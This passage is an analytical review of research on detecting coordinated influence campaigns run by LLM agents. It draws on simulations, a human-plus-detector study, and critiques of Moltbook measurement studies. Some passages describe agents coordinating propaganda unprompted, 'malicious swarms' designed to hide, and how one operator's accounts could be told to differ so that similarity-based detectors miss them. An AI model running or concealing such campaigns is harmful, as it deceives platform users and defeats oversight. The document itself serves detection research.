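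Antonakaki and Ioannidis also replaced most of the real channels with simulated ones. A language model ran 100 channels, each based on a real channel's past posts, while 20 official channels kept their real messages. Every detector failed. The detector that compared meanings had found a similar campaign perfectly among real channels, but here its AUROC was about 0.6. The main reason was that the simulated channels wrote such similar posts that their typical coordination score was about 40 times that of the real ones. The campaign channels also published more ordinary posts than before, which diluted their message.

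In some runs, the simulated channels could read the campaign's posts. Between 10 and 15 of them then repeated its claims in their own posts, and the detector flagged many of these channels too. It could not distinguish the campaign's members from the channels they had influenced.

Planting a known campaign in real data is a fairer test than simulating everything, because the detector has to work on the variety of real posts. The test is still limited because the campaign channels had only two weeks of history, and real operators may use older accounts. The full simulation is a poor model of Telegram but may be closer to a network of agents.

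### Combining people with detectors

Users can notice things that detectors miss. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a five-day experiment on DartPost, a social media site built for research. The researchers recruited 225 people in the United States, 86 of whom were active, and added 80 bots that promoted views on topics such as a wealth tax and genetically modified food. A program trained by trial and error, rather than a language model, chose the bots' actions and adapted them during the campaign. Each day, participants reported accounts they suspected, and nobody told them whether they were right.

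Participants did not get better at spotting bots over the five days. Reports were more reliable when several people flagged the same account. Of the accounts reported once, 47 percent were bots, compared with 86 percent of the seven accounts reported four times. But nobody reported 38 of the 80 bots.

The researchers combined the reports, giving more weight to people who had been more accurate. They compared the result with detectors trained on older benchmarks. People had a precision of 0.672, while the best of these detectors reached only 0.564. One detector simply flagged everyone. For the next comparison, La Gatta and colleagues retrained the detectors on labelled accounts from the experiment itself:

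| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's reports, weighted | 0.672 | 0.513 | 0.582 |
| Best single detector, a Llama language model | 0.709 | 0.793 | 0.749 |
| Weighted average of detectors | 0.831 | 0.675 | 0.745 |
| Weighted average of detectors and people | 0.871 | 0.675 | 0.761 |

Combinations of people and detectors did best because the two made different mistakes. They agreed barely more often than chance. People judged only the accounts they came across, but they were fairly precise about those, and the detectors covered the rest. Adding people's judgments to the detectors' average raised precision by four percentage points and left recall unchanged.

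The gain in F1 was small. La Gatta and colleagues report a higher F1, 0.801, for another method that takes votes among every possible subgroup of people and detectors. But the precision and recall they published for it, 0.741 and 0.746, give an F1 of about 0.74, slightly below that of the best single detector.

A platform probably could not match these results against a new campaign, because it would have no labelled accounts from that campaign to retrain its detectors on. The researchers also used the correct answers to decide how much to trust each participant, whereas a platform would have to rely on a person's earlier record. Bots were also unusually common in the comparison. The detector that flagged every account had a precision of 0.513, which implies that about half the accounts were bots. Precision would be lower where bots are rarer.

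### Agents that coordinated without instructions

In these tests, researchers or their software planned the campaigns. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would organise one themselves. The team, mostly at the University of Southern California (USC), simulated a site like X with 50 agents. Ten were campaigners instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election, and half of these users opposed the campaign's views.

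The researchers tested the campaigners under three conditions. In the first, the campaigners knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew which accounts were their teammates. In the third, they met every five rounds to review their results and propose tactics, and another agent turned the most common proposals into a shared plan. People had set the goal, but nobody told the campaigners how to coordinate. Each condition ran three times, for 50 rounds each time.

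| Average result | Goal only | Teammates known | Shared plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaigners' reposts that went to other campaigners | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Similarity in what pairs of campaigners reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Similarity of campaigners' own posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Reposts by ordinary users, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

Telling the campaigners who their teammates were had nearly as much effect on several measures as letting them plan together. They copied what had worked for others, and one gave as its reason for reposting a message that it had "already gained engagement from several teammates".

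In the first condition, campaigners who did not know their teammates still reposted one another most of the time and wrote very similar posts, probably because they had the same goal and nearly the same instructions. Similarity between agents is therefore weak evidence that they are communicating or even know about each other.

The campaigners stood out from the ordinary users, whose similarity in reposts was only 0.11. The researchers did not test a detector, but they advise platforms to look at how accounts behave together, according to the university's announcement, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026). The announcement also reports consistent results from a later simulation with 500 agents.

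These campaigners were not told to hide. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of agents that would hide. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little supervision and can work across several platforms. They fear that such agents could make a fringe opinion look like a consensus, or harass a journalist in a seemingly spontaneous outcry. They want platforms to monitor continuously for unusual coordination and submit to public audits. Because they expect attackers to adapt, they aim to make campaigns more expensive and riskier rather than to stop them all.

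### Do such campaigns persuade anyone?

Schroeder and colleagues themselves cite Russia's Twitter campaign around the 2016 US election as a reason for doubt. One percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. But Schroeder and colleagues argue that cost and speed limited human operators, and that AI removes these limits. They also cite laboratory studies in which language models changed deeply held beliefs.

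Which side is right depends on what limited the older campaigns. AI agents could make a large difference if the limit was the cost of writing and testing messages, but more and better messages may achieve little if the limit was the difficulty of reaching people who did not already agree. Participants in a laboratory study read what the researchers show them, whereas users of a social network can scroll past. Di Marco and colleagues' mixed results on the influence of coordinated accounts do not show which explanation is correct.

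The USC simulation cannot settle the question either, because its audience consisted of language models. Simulated users who already shared the campaign's views adopted its hashtag faster than opponents did. Orlando and colleagues caution that using a hashtag does not mean agreeing with the campaign. When the campaigners coordinated better, they got more reposts but not more comments or a more diverse audience.

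## What has been measured on Moltbook, a network of AI agents?

In the USC simulation, the researchers had created every agent and knew which ones were campaigning. Researchers who study Moltbook see only public data, mainly profiles, posts, comments and vote counts. Three studies from 2026 used such data to look for human prompting, coordinated attention and accounts run in bulk, and their results seem at first to conflict. One attributed human influence to 55 percent of the accounts it could classify, and another flagged 66 percent of all active accounts as puppets. The third found thousands of coordinated bursts of activity, nearly all shorter than a day.

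### Using timing to detect human prompting

Moltbook became famous in its first week because agents there discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and posted manifestos against humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) examines whether agents produced this material on their own or people prompted it.

The method depends on how OpenClaw agents work. A scheduler called the heartbeat wakes the agent at set intervals. The agent then fetches a list of instructions from Moltbook, reads the forum, and may post. In Moltbook's first days, these instructions told agents to wait at least four hours between visits. Li reasoned that an agent left to itself would post at fairly regular intervals, while a person could tell an agent to post at any time.

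For each account, Li measured the variation in the gaps between successive posts by dividing their standard deviation by their mean. Gaps of 3, 4 and 5 hours give a variation of 0.25, while gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours, which have the same mean, give 1.30. An account that posts at completely random moments has a variation of about 1.

The data covered Moltbook's first two weeks and included 226,938 posts. Of the 55,932 accounts, only 9,838 had the five posts that the method required:

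| Variation | Interpretation | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Ambiguous | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

Li then traced six well-known themes, including Crustafarianism and the claims of consciousness, to the first accounts that posted about them. Only four of the six had a timing classification, and none of those four was in the autonomous group. This is weak evidence, because if 15.3 percent of accounts are autonomous, four accounts picked at random will include no autonomous one about half the time.

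The paper also argues that themes which faded after an early shutdown of the site had depended on human effort. For example, anti-human posts fell from 0.43 to 0.06 percent of the total. But a theme can evidently fade without people having prompted it. The phrase "my human" also fell, from 17.2 to 4.4 percent, and Li attributes its popularity to suggestions in Moltbook's own instructions.

### How regular is an agent that runs by itself?

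The cut-off of 0.5 is stricter than it looks. Suppose an agent wakes every T hours and posts with probability p each time, regardless of what it did before. The number of wakings from one post to the next then has a mean of 1/p and a variance of (1 − p)/p². The gap in hours is T times that number, so T cancels out when the standard deviation is divided by the mean:

variation = √(1 − p)

The variation is below 0.5 only if an agent posts on more than 75% of its wakings. An agent that posts on half of its wakings has a variation of 0.71 and counts as ambiguous, even though nobody has prompted it.

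Silence is normal for these agents. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) explains that an OpenClaw agent with nothing to report can end a heartbeat without sending a message. Schedule changes and interruptions can push the variation above 1, but skipped turns alone cannot, so they don't explain why more than half of the accounts landed in the human-influenced group.

OpenClaw's default heartbeat interval is 30 minutes, or an hour in some set-ups, and owners can restrict heartbeats to certain hours of the day. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared archived copies of Moltbook's instructions and found that Moltbook's own interval dropped from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, during the period that Li studied. The shutdown fell in the same period. Li removed gaps of less than a second but describes no correction for the shutdown.

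Each of the invented agents below runs without any human prompting:

| Behaviour | Variation | Classed as |
|---|---|---|
| Posts every four hours | 0 | Autonomous |
| Wakes every four hours and posts half the time | 0.71 | Ambiguous |
| Posts every four hours for four days, then every half hour for five | 1.23 | Human-influenced |
| Posts every half hour, but only for 16 hours a day | 1.77 | Human-influenced |
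| Posts every four hours, with one 68-hour outage among 30 normal gaps | 1.86 | Human-influenced |

The third agent does exactly what Moltbook's instructions suggested at each stage, and its timing still counts as a sign of a human hand.

Errors in the other direction are likely too, because five posts provide only four gaps. An account that posts at random times has a 13 to 20 percent chance of producing four gaps with a variation below 0.5, depending on which of the two usual standard deviation formulas the researcher uses. Some of the 15.3 percent may therefore be accounts with few posts whose gaps happened to be even. Li found that extending the data from ten days to fourteen lowered the autonomous share by 4.7 percentage points, as accounts that had looked regular turned out not to be.

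Data on plainly automated accounts also count against the method. Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated the same measure for the 100 busiest accounts still active in early March and classed 99 as irregular, with a variation well above 0.7. The busiest had made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, too fast for anyone to have typed a prompt for each one. These accounts are not typical, and the analysis included comments, which Li left out, but they show that a program can post at very irregular intervals.

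*Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) looked for a four-hour rhythm in activity across the whole site. On a scale from 0 (activity spread evenly over the four-hour cycle) to 1 (all of it at the same point), the result was 0.03. Individual agents may still have kept to a four-hour cycle, since thousands of agents waking at different moments would produce a nearly flat total.

*Autoreflection* (2026), a study of three early Moltbook agents, accepts that very regular timing can establish that an account is automated, but treats irregular timing as only a hint of human involvement. It lists other reasons an agent might post off schedule: someone mentioned it, the site made it wait and try again, its owner's laptop was off, or its owner ran out of paid usage.

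Even perfect regularity shows only that a program made the posts. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) points out that people can use their own software to post through agent accounts. A script that publishes a person's adverts every four hours would count as autonomous by this measure. Every agent also works from instructions that a person wrote or accepted, so an agent told to promote a cryptocurrency may need no further prompting and still only be doing what its owner wants.

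### The shutdown used as validation

Li had no accounts known to be self-running or human-run, so the main check on the timing method was a shutdown of the site. Wiz had discovered that anyone could read Moltbook's database. According to Li, the site then went offline, and every agent needed new login credentials when it returned. If the timing method worked, self-running and human-run accounts should have come back at different speeds.

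The paper contradicts itself about which accounts came back first after the shutdown. According to one passage, human-run accounts did, because 87.7 percent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. According to another, self-running agents resumed "before human operators re-engaged", and the autonomous share rose from 9.2 percent just before the restart to 47.9 percent over the next few days. Both sets of figures could be correct because they cover different periods, but the explanations are incompatible, since only the first requires self-running agents to wait for their owners to log them in again. If either order counts as confirming the method, the shutdown cannot test it.

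The 87.7 percent figure is also biased by the shutdown itself. Any account that posted both before and after the shutdown has a very long gap in its record, which raises its variation whoever runs it. Accounts that joined later have no such gap. The first accounts to return probably included many older ones, so they would look irregular even if no person had prompted them. The overall figure of 36.9 percent is also puzzling, because the main results put the irregular share at 54.8 percent.

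The rise to 47.9 percent has a different weakness, because Li calculated it from only a few days of data and accounts tend to look more regular over short periods.

The length of the shutdown is uncertain too. Li calls it a 44-hour shutdown but dates it from 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February (UTC), which is almost 68 hours. The 44-hour figure would fit if the site returned on 2 February. Agents may have kept posting even during those 44 hours. An archive that Eziz used contains 38,166 posts from a 42-hour period between 31 January and 2 February, and most of that period falls within the supposed shutdown. The archive has no comments from the period, probably because it failed to collect them. Zerhoudi and colleagues report a spike in activity around 1 and 2 February, and *MoltNet* (2026) lists several datasets that cover both days. Li's own data include comments from 2 February.

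Li acknowledges working under extreme time pressure and relying heavily on AI tools, which may explain some of the inconsistencies. People probably did stage some of the posts that made headlines, but the 54.8 percent figure is not a usable estimate of how many agents people were prompting. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which analyses 61 days of activity, makes no such estimate because Moltbook does not verify how autonomous its agents are.

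### Four accounts that flooded the comments

Li's finding about four accounts is better supported. EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments collected up to 5 February, or 32.4 percent. Of their comments with a readable date, 99.8 percent were posted on 5 February. EnronEnjoyer must have averaged about one comment every two seconds that day.

There were 877 posts on which at least two of the four accounts commented. The median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and about three quarters of the gaps were shorter than a minute. The accounts also usually commented early, and between 97 and 99 percent of the posts they commented on had fewer than ten upvotes, compared with about 60 percent for other commenters. Li concludes that one person controlled all four accounts through a script that worked through new posts and left a comment from each account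 in turn.

Li compared the meanings of pairs of comments by the same account. The average similarity was 0.157 for the four accounts and 0.258 for 200 randomly chosen ones, so a detector that looks for repetitive text would have ranked the four accounts as less suspicious than ordinary ones.

Li treats this variety as evidence against a single operator and suggests that there were several, or that someone deliberately varied the prompts. But comments by different members of the group had an average similarity of 0.160, almost the same as comments by the same member. This would be expected if a single program wrote for all four accounts, so the variety does little to weaken the case for a common operator.

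The 12-second gap is less conclusive than it seems, because Li's benchmark for unrelated accounts assumes that they comment at random moments. On Moltbook, such accounts often react to the same new post at once. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that, among posts that received any comments, half got the first one within about a minute. Two unrelated programs that both answer new posts immediately would often comment seconds apart. A null model, like those used for coordination networks, would have to account for this speed.

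The sudden flood of comments on one day is further evidence of common control, although Moltbook also told all agents to visit more often that day, 5 February. It is less clear whether the flood ended. The four accounts' share of collected comments fell to 0.5 percent afterwards, but by then Li had stopped collecting comments on every post and was prioritising heavily discussed ones. The four accounts had favoured posts with few votes, so the new procedure might have missed their comments. Common control is still the most likely explanation for the timing, the targets and the shared day taken together, but only Moltbook's login records could confirm it.

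The 32.4 percent figure is a share of the collected comments. Moltbook received about 3.86 million comments during the two weeks, and Li collected 11.6 percent of them. The 131,399 comments are only 3.4 percent of the 3.86 million, although the accounts may have written others that Li did not collect. Zerhoudi and colleagues report as many as 2.2 million comments on a single day in early February.

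Missing data may also explain another apparent sign of manipulation. In Li's collection, 39 percent of the comments had no author name. The paper attributes this either to automated commenting by the platform or to an attempt to hide who wrote the comments. In the archive that Eziz used, which ends on 4 February, the share was 0.4 percent. A fault in Li's later collection would explain the difference at least as well as either of the paper's explanations.

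Other floods were larger and cruder. 10a Labs identified two spam campaigns that produced thousands of posts in short bursts, peaking at about 5,000 in one minute. De Marzo and colleagues removed spam floods from their much longer record by looking for threads in which fewer than half of the comments had unique text or fewer than a fifth came from different accounts. They found 33,578 such posts, or 0.8 percent of the total. This filter works when a few accounts comment repeatedly on one thread, but it can miss accounts that leave a single, differently worded comment on each of thousands of posts, as the four accounts mostly seem to have done.

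### MoltGraph and coordinated attention

*MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) looked for groups of agents that gave attention to the same post. Its dataset covers 30 days from 28 January and contains 11,874 agents, 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments, a small part of what Moltbook published in that time.

One study of Moltbook defines a coordination episode as at least five different agents commenting on or upvoting the same item within ten minutes. When such ten-minute windows overlap, they count as one episode. By this definition there were 5,479 episodes on posts, which involved an average of 8.78 agents and lasted about four minutes. Of these, 98.33 percent lasted less than a day.

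That last figure follows almost automatically from the definition of an episode. An episode lasts a day only if groups of five agents keep arriving at the same post for 24 hours with no long pause, and few posts on any site hold attention that steadily. The figure is therefore weak evidence about whether the groups behind the episodes were short-lived, since one group could cause a separate four-minute episode every day for a month.

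An episode can also occur without coordination. Suppose 1,000 unconnected agents check the forum every half hour, each at a different moment. In any ten minutes, about 333 of them will read the list of posts. If 2 percent of those agents comment on the top post, it will receive comments from about seven agents, enough to count as an episode. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that coordination can be innocent, but their rule has no null model to distinguish coordination from coincidence.

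Mukherjee and colleagues also built labels for suspicious coordination from Moltbook's own spam marks. A post counts as a positive case if the site marked it as spam and it attracted a burst of attention. An agent counts if it repeatedly took part in such bursts. They call these labels weak because the site's marks can be wrong, late or biased, and nobody checked them independently. A detector trained on them might learn only to imitate Moltbook's spam filter.

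The researchers found that coordinated posts received 506 percent more engagement in their first five days, or about six times as much, as similar uncoordinated posts from the same community and around the same time. Coordinated posts also appeared 243 percent more often in 31 snapshots of the site's lists of posts. When the researchers left out accounts linked to running the platform, the gaps shrank to 365 and 105 percent.

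The initial burst of activity could alone account for much of the sixfold gap in engagement between coordinated posts and others, so the gap doesn't show that coordination multiplied a post's audience by six. A post counts as coordinated only if at least five agents engaged with it in a short time, and those same comments and votes count towards its engagement over five days. The researchers thus selected posts partly for the outcome they then measured. The average episode involved almost nine agents, while posts across the whole dataset averaged about 1.8 comments.

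A second difficulty is that an interesting post may attract both an early burst and lasting attention, without one causing the other. Matching posts by community and time does not rule this out. Mukherjee and colleagues describe the results as associations, not effects of coordination.

An experiment could separate the two. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite one on a human website, where researchers gave randomly chosen items a single upvote and found that this made further upvotes 32 percent more likely. On Moltbook, researchers could add a burst of comments to randomly chosen posts and count only later engagement.

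The results for comments contain an error. The paper reports 13 episodes with an average of 4.15 agents each, but an episode requires at least five. The results for posts do not have this error, but they depend on how an episode is defined. The gap in engagement ranged from 352 to 506 percent when the researchers varied the minimum number of agents and the length of the window.

### Two thirds of accounts flagged as puppets

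The highest estimate of manipulation comes from Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*. Their main subject was the shape of discussions on Moltbook, where a few central agents attract comments from many others who rarely interact. To see whether fake accounts were responsible for this pattern, they tried to identify and remove "puppets", by which they meant coordinated inauthentic accounts. They applied four rules to 174,458 agents that had been active between January and March:

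| Rule | What triggers it | Accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | More than 847 posts in three months | 410 |
| Bursts | At least three posts in a row, less than a second apart | 98,504 |
| Duplicate text | Nearly identical posts by one agent or a cluster of agents | 80,960 |
| Synchrony | More than ten agents posting in one thread within five seconds | 27 |

An account counted as a puppet if it triggered at least one rule, and 115,232 accounts, or 66.1 percent, did. Requiring two rules lowered the share to 37.0 percent, and only 32 accounts triggered three.

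The rules on bursts and duplicate text caught almost all of the flagged accounts, and both can flag an account that has no connection to any other. A program that sends the same message three times in two seconds triggers both rules, even if its owner runs no other agent. Only the synchrony rule always requires several accounts to act together, and it flagged 27. The 66.1 percent therefore mostly measures fast or repetitive automation rather than deception.

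Lu and colleagues' counts show that two of the four signals they call independent are correlated. About 64,600 accounts triggered both the burst rule and the duplicate-text rule, compared with about 45,700 expected by chance if the rules were unrelated. Sending the same post several times in quick succession can trigger both rules, so the second flag adds less evidence than an independent signal would.

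The researchers inspected 200 flagged accounts by hand and judged 94 percent to be puppets. This is weak evidence of precision because the inspectors did not know who ran the accounts. With public data, they could confirm that an account posted rapidly or repeated itself, but the rules had already detected that. They could not easily check whether it secretly belonged to a group. The paper gives no estimate of recall because no list of real puppets exists.

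Lu and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound, since the rule on duplicates would miss paraphrased text. But it is a lower bound only if nearly all the flagged accounts are puppets, which the inspection could not establish. This uncertainty does little to weaken their argument, because a few agents still dominated discussions whether the researchers removed 66 percent of accounts, 37 percent or none.

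### Why the three studies disagree

The studies disagree mainly because they measured different things. Li looked for people prompting individual agents, Mukherjee and colleagues for groups that reacted to the same item, and Lu and colleagues for accounts that posted in bulk. The table applies their rules to four invented cases:

| Case | Timing of posts | Coordination episodes | Puppet rules |
|---|---|---|---|
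| A script posts the same advert every four hours | Autonomous | Not flagged | Flagged for duplicate text |
| A person dictates original posts at odd hours | Human-influenced | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| Twenty unconnected agents comment on a popular post within ten minutes | Not assessed | Flagged | Not flagged |
| One operator's four accounts leave varied comments 12 seconds apart | Not assessed | Not flagged | Not flagged |

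The last case resembles the four accounts that flooded Moltbook. Four accounts alone are too few for a coordination episode, which needs five, and far too few for the synchrony rule. Li's timing measure excludes comments, so it would also have missed them. Li found the group only by looking at which accounts had commented most. None of the three main methods, then, was designed to catch the best-documented case of probable common control on Moltbook.

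The studies also treated gaps of less than a second in opposite ways. Li discarded them as duplicate submissions, while Lu and colleagues counted them as a sign of puppetry, and this sign flagged more accounts than any other. If technical faults caused many of these gaps, the burst rule flagged thousands of accounts because of a software problem.

*Agents in the Wild* (2026) counted 28,639 mentions of the keyword for minting a cryptocurrency called CLAW in a set of 137,485 posts. In one group of CLAW posts that Li examined, 64 percent were classed as coming from autonomous accounts. Minting posts probably follow a fixed format, in which case the duplicate-text rule would flag the same accounts as puppets. Both labels could describe the behaviour accurately, since an agent can repeat a formula on schedule unprompted, but neither shows who set up the agent.

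Differences in definition also explain why one study found thousands of coordinated episodes and another found only 27 synchronised accounts. The first required five agents within ten minutes, while the second required more than ten within five seconds. The populations also differed. Li classified accounts with at least five posts from the first two weeks, when the site was most chaotic, while Lu and colleagues included every active account over about two months.

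More data of the same kind would not settle the matter, because none of the studies had ground truth for what it was meant to detect. Researchers can create some ground truth by running agents themselves. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which Moltbook agents woke every 20 minutes for a week, about 400 times each. The researchers restarted some sessions by hand after technical problems, occasionally at a different frequency. Applying the timing method to such agents would show how often it misclassifies self-running agents as prompted. Applying it to a second set of agents, prompted by people at recorded times, would show how many prompted agents it detects.

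Showing that accounts share an owner requires other evidence. Researchers could plant groups of their own accounts and measure how many a method detects, but they would need registration records, or perhaps answers from the agents themselves, to find out who runs the existing accounts.

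## Which warning signs still mean something when everyone is an agent?

Bot detectors looked for signs of automation, and later for accounts that behaved too much alike. On an agent network almost every account is automated, and agents that run on the same language model can behave alike without any link between them. An overseer therefore has to reassess what each warning sign indicates.

### What a "bot" label is worth among agents

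Suppose that 99 percent of the accounts on a network are agents, and that a bot detector has 90 percent recall and a 5 percent false positive rate:

| | Labelled bot | Labelled human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 8,910 | 990 | 9,900 |
| People | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| All accounts | 8,915 | 1,085 | 10,000 |

More than 99.9 percent of the "bot" labels are right, but the overseer learns almost nothing from them, because any account was already 99 percent likely to be an agent. Only 95 of the 1,085 accounts labelled human, about 9 percent, belong to people. If a platform gave special privileges to the accounts labelled human, most of the recipients would be agents.

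Harmful agents are the accounts worth finding, and they may be as rare as bots once were, or rarer. If 10 of 10,000 agents are harmful, fewer than 2 percent of the agents flagged by a detector with the same error rates would be harmful. For half of the flagged agents to be harmful, the detector's false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09 percent.

Nobody knows the true share of harmful agents. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) analysed 370,737 posts from Moltbook's first 12 days and reports that 12.8 percent contained adversarial (hostile or manipulative) content. If the same share of agents were harmful, about 73 percent of the detector's flags would be right. But the figure is a share of posts, and a few agents can write many posts. It also comes from an automatic classifier, which makes its own errors.

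### Signs that a program is at work

*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that clumsy language used to give bots away because older ones followed scripts and fixed rules. An agent whose operator is not deceiving anyone has no need to pass for a person, but it usually writes fluently anyway, so neither stiff nor natural prose now suggests wrongdoing. Human-likeness matters only when an account claims to be human. For example, a shopping agent that poses as a human buyer deceives the seller, regardless of how well it writes.

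Posting speed was once almost proof of automation, since nobody can type a hundred posts a minute, but an honest agent can easily post that fast. Large differences in activity are also normal. De Marzo and colleagues found that a few communities and posts on Moltbook attract most of the activity, much as on human forums, so a rule that flagged anything far above the average would keep flagging ordinary popular threads. High volume still matters because a flood of posts crowds out everyone else's, whoever sends it.

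Regular timing was a sign of a bot because people sleep and get distracted. But agents often run on schedules, and on Moltbook timing did not reliably separate self-running agents from prompted ones. Simultaneous activity is also a much weaker sign of coordination among agents, because unconnected agents whose schedules happen to coincide will react to new posts at the same time all day.

### Signs of a common source

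Identical posts from several accounts used to suggest that one person was running them, but copying is common on Moltbook. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that seven templates, which agents copied word for word, made up 16.1 percent of all messages. Some messages repeated in loops, and the study could not establish whether these were organised spam or the output of a model that had got stuck. In the *Behind the Prompt* data, 32.9 percent of posts were duplicates, with the same title and body.

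Copied text still shows that accounts share a source, but that source may be a public template or another agent's post. Copied text is stronger evidence when it includes something that neither the model nor the forum could have supplied. For example, if two agents recommend the same unpublished payment address, either one got it from the other or both got it from a third party.

Similar opinions were never strong evidence among people, who often agree, but a sudden chorus of strangers could reveal a fake crowd. Agents agree more easily. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. (A correlation of 0 means that errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly.)

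A standard formula shows how little a crowd of such forecasters adds. If n equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation r, their average is as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Fifty forecasters with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 4.6 independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.77, they are equivalent to 1.3. Agreement among fifty agents is therefore weak evidence either that they are secretly linked or that they are right.

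Shared infrastructure was one of the best warning signs platforms had, because strangers seldom use the same phone or payment card. But agents whose operators have never met may share a cloud server, an agent program and a model provider. Agents also commonly share an operator. De Marzo and colleagues note that Wiz's figures for Moltbook work out to an average of 88 registered agents per person.

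Shared private credentials are still a useful sign. Two agents that use the same payment card or secret key probably have the same operator, although that does not show that the operator is doing anything wrong. Outsiders rarely see such records. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) analysed public logs of thousands of agents that had edited a wiki. The network address field held only five distinct values, each belonging to a single agent, so it could not link any agents.

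### Network shape and sudden changes

Fake accounts on human networks often followed one another in dense clusters or had lopsided connections. Moltbook's ordinary members also form a lopsided network. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that the top tenth of agents receive nearly half of all incoming interactions, and that well-connected agents deal mainly with poorly connected ones. The number of connections still grows with the number of members much as it does among people.

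Votes are even more concentrated. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one member has nearly everything. It was 0.601 for the posts agents wrote and 0.992 for the upvotes they received. Upvotes also rise more slowly with the number of comments among agents than among people. On Reddit, a post with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook, it has about six times as many, by De Marzo and colleagues' estimate.

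An account on a human site with thousands of followers it doesn't follow back might have bought them, but that pattern is common on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. A detector therefore needs a baseline from agent networks. Forum data would be the wrong baseline for a work team, where one lead agent may exchange messages with hundreds of helpers that never contact each other.

A sudden change in behaviour can mean that an account has a new owner or purpose. Ariyarathne and colleagues divided accounts' histories into short segments and measured how much each segment differed from everything before it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across several datasets, human accounts mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.3. Bots hardly changed in some datasets and changed drastically in others. Accounts in the same campaign tended to change in similar ways.

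An honest agent's behavior may change overnight because its operator has switched models or rewritten its instructions. Thousands may change at once when a provider updates a model, or when a forum tells its members to visit more often, as Moltbook did in February. An overseer should therefore compare an agent with others on the same model and platform. If one shopping agent starts sending its user's files to strangers while similar agents carry on as before, the change is worth investigating, whether someone hijacked the agent, its operator gave it new orders, or a post it read redirected it.

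| Sign | Why it worked among people | What honest agents do | Value on an agent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | Scripted bots wrote clumsily | Write fluently without pretending to be human | Lost, unless an account claims to be human |
| Speed and volume | People type slowly | Post as fast as their software allows | Lost as a sign of deception, but floods still do harm |
| Regular timing | People sleep and get distracted | Follow schedules, sometimes the same one | Mostly lost |
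| Copied text | Strangers rarely write identical posts | Repeat public templates | Changed: strong only for text with no public source |
| Similar opinions | A sudden chorus could be a fake crowd | Agree because their models are alike | Mostly lost |
| Network shape | Fake accounts had unusual connections | Form lopsided networks | Changed: needs a new baseline for each kind of network |
| Shared infrastructure | Strangers rarely share devices or cards | Share servers, software and providers | Kept for private credentials, weak for the rest |
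| Sudden change | It could reveal a new owner or purpose | Change with updates and new instructions | Kept, if similar agents did not change too |

### How alike are agents that have never met?

The hardest accounts to judge are agents that run on the same model. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how often such agents make the same choice without any contact. They put 12 open questions, such as "name any city in the world", to 301 people and 16 language models. Each model answered each question 50 times under each of three instructions, with no memory of its other answers. The table shows how often two people, or two copies of one model, gave the same answer:

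| Instruction | Two people | Two copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Try to match your partner | 31% | 72% |
| Try to differ from your partner | 4% | 27% |

When they had no reason to match, copies of one model agreed about four times as often as people did. The rate for copies ranged from 28 percent for a small DeepSeek model to 92 percent for Google's Gemma 3 27B. Two different models agreed 36 percent of the time, so using another company's model reduces the resemblance but does not remove it.

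The last row shows a problem for detectors that look for unusual similarity. An operator with fifty secret accounts on one model could instruct them all to differ. If their posts followed the pattern in this experiment, they would match about 27 percent of the time, while unconnected agents on that model would match 58 percent of the time, so the detector would rank the operator's accounts as less suspicious than the unconnected agents. An overseer would need to look for unusually low similarity as well as unusually high similarity.

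Different models also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, they did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random guessing. Agreement was higher between models that came from the same company, shared an underlying design, or were more accurate.

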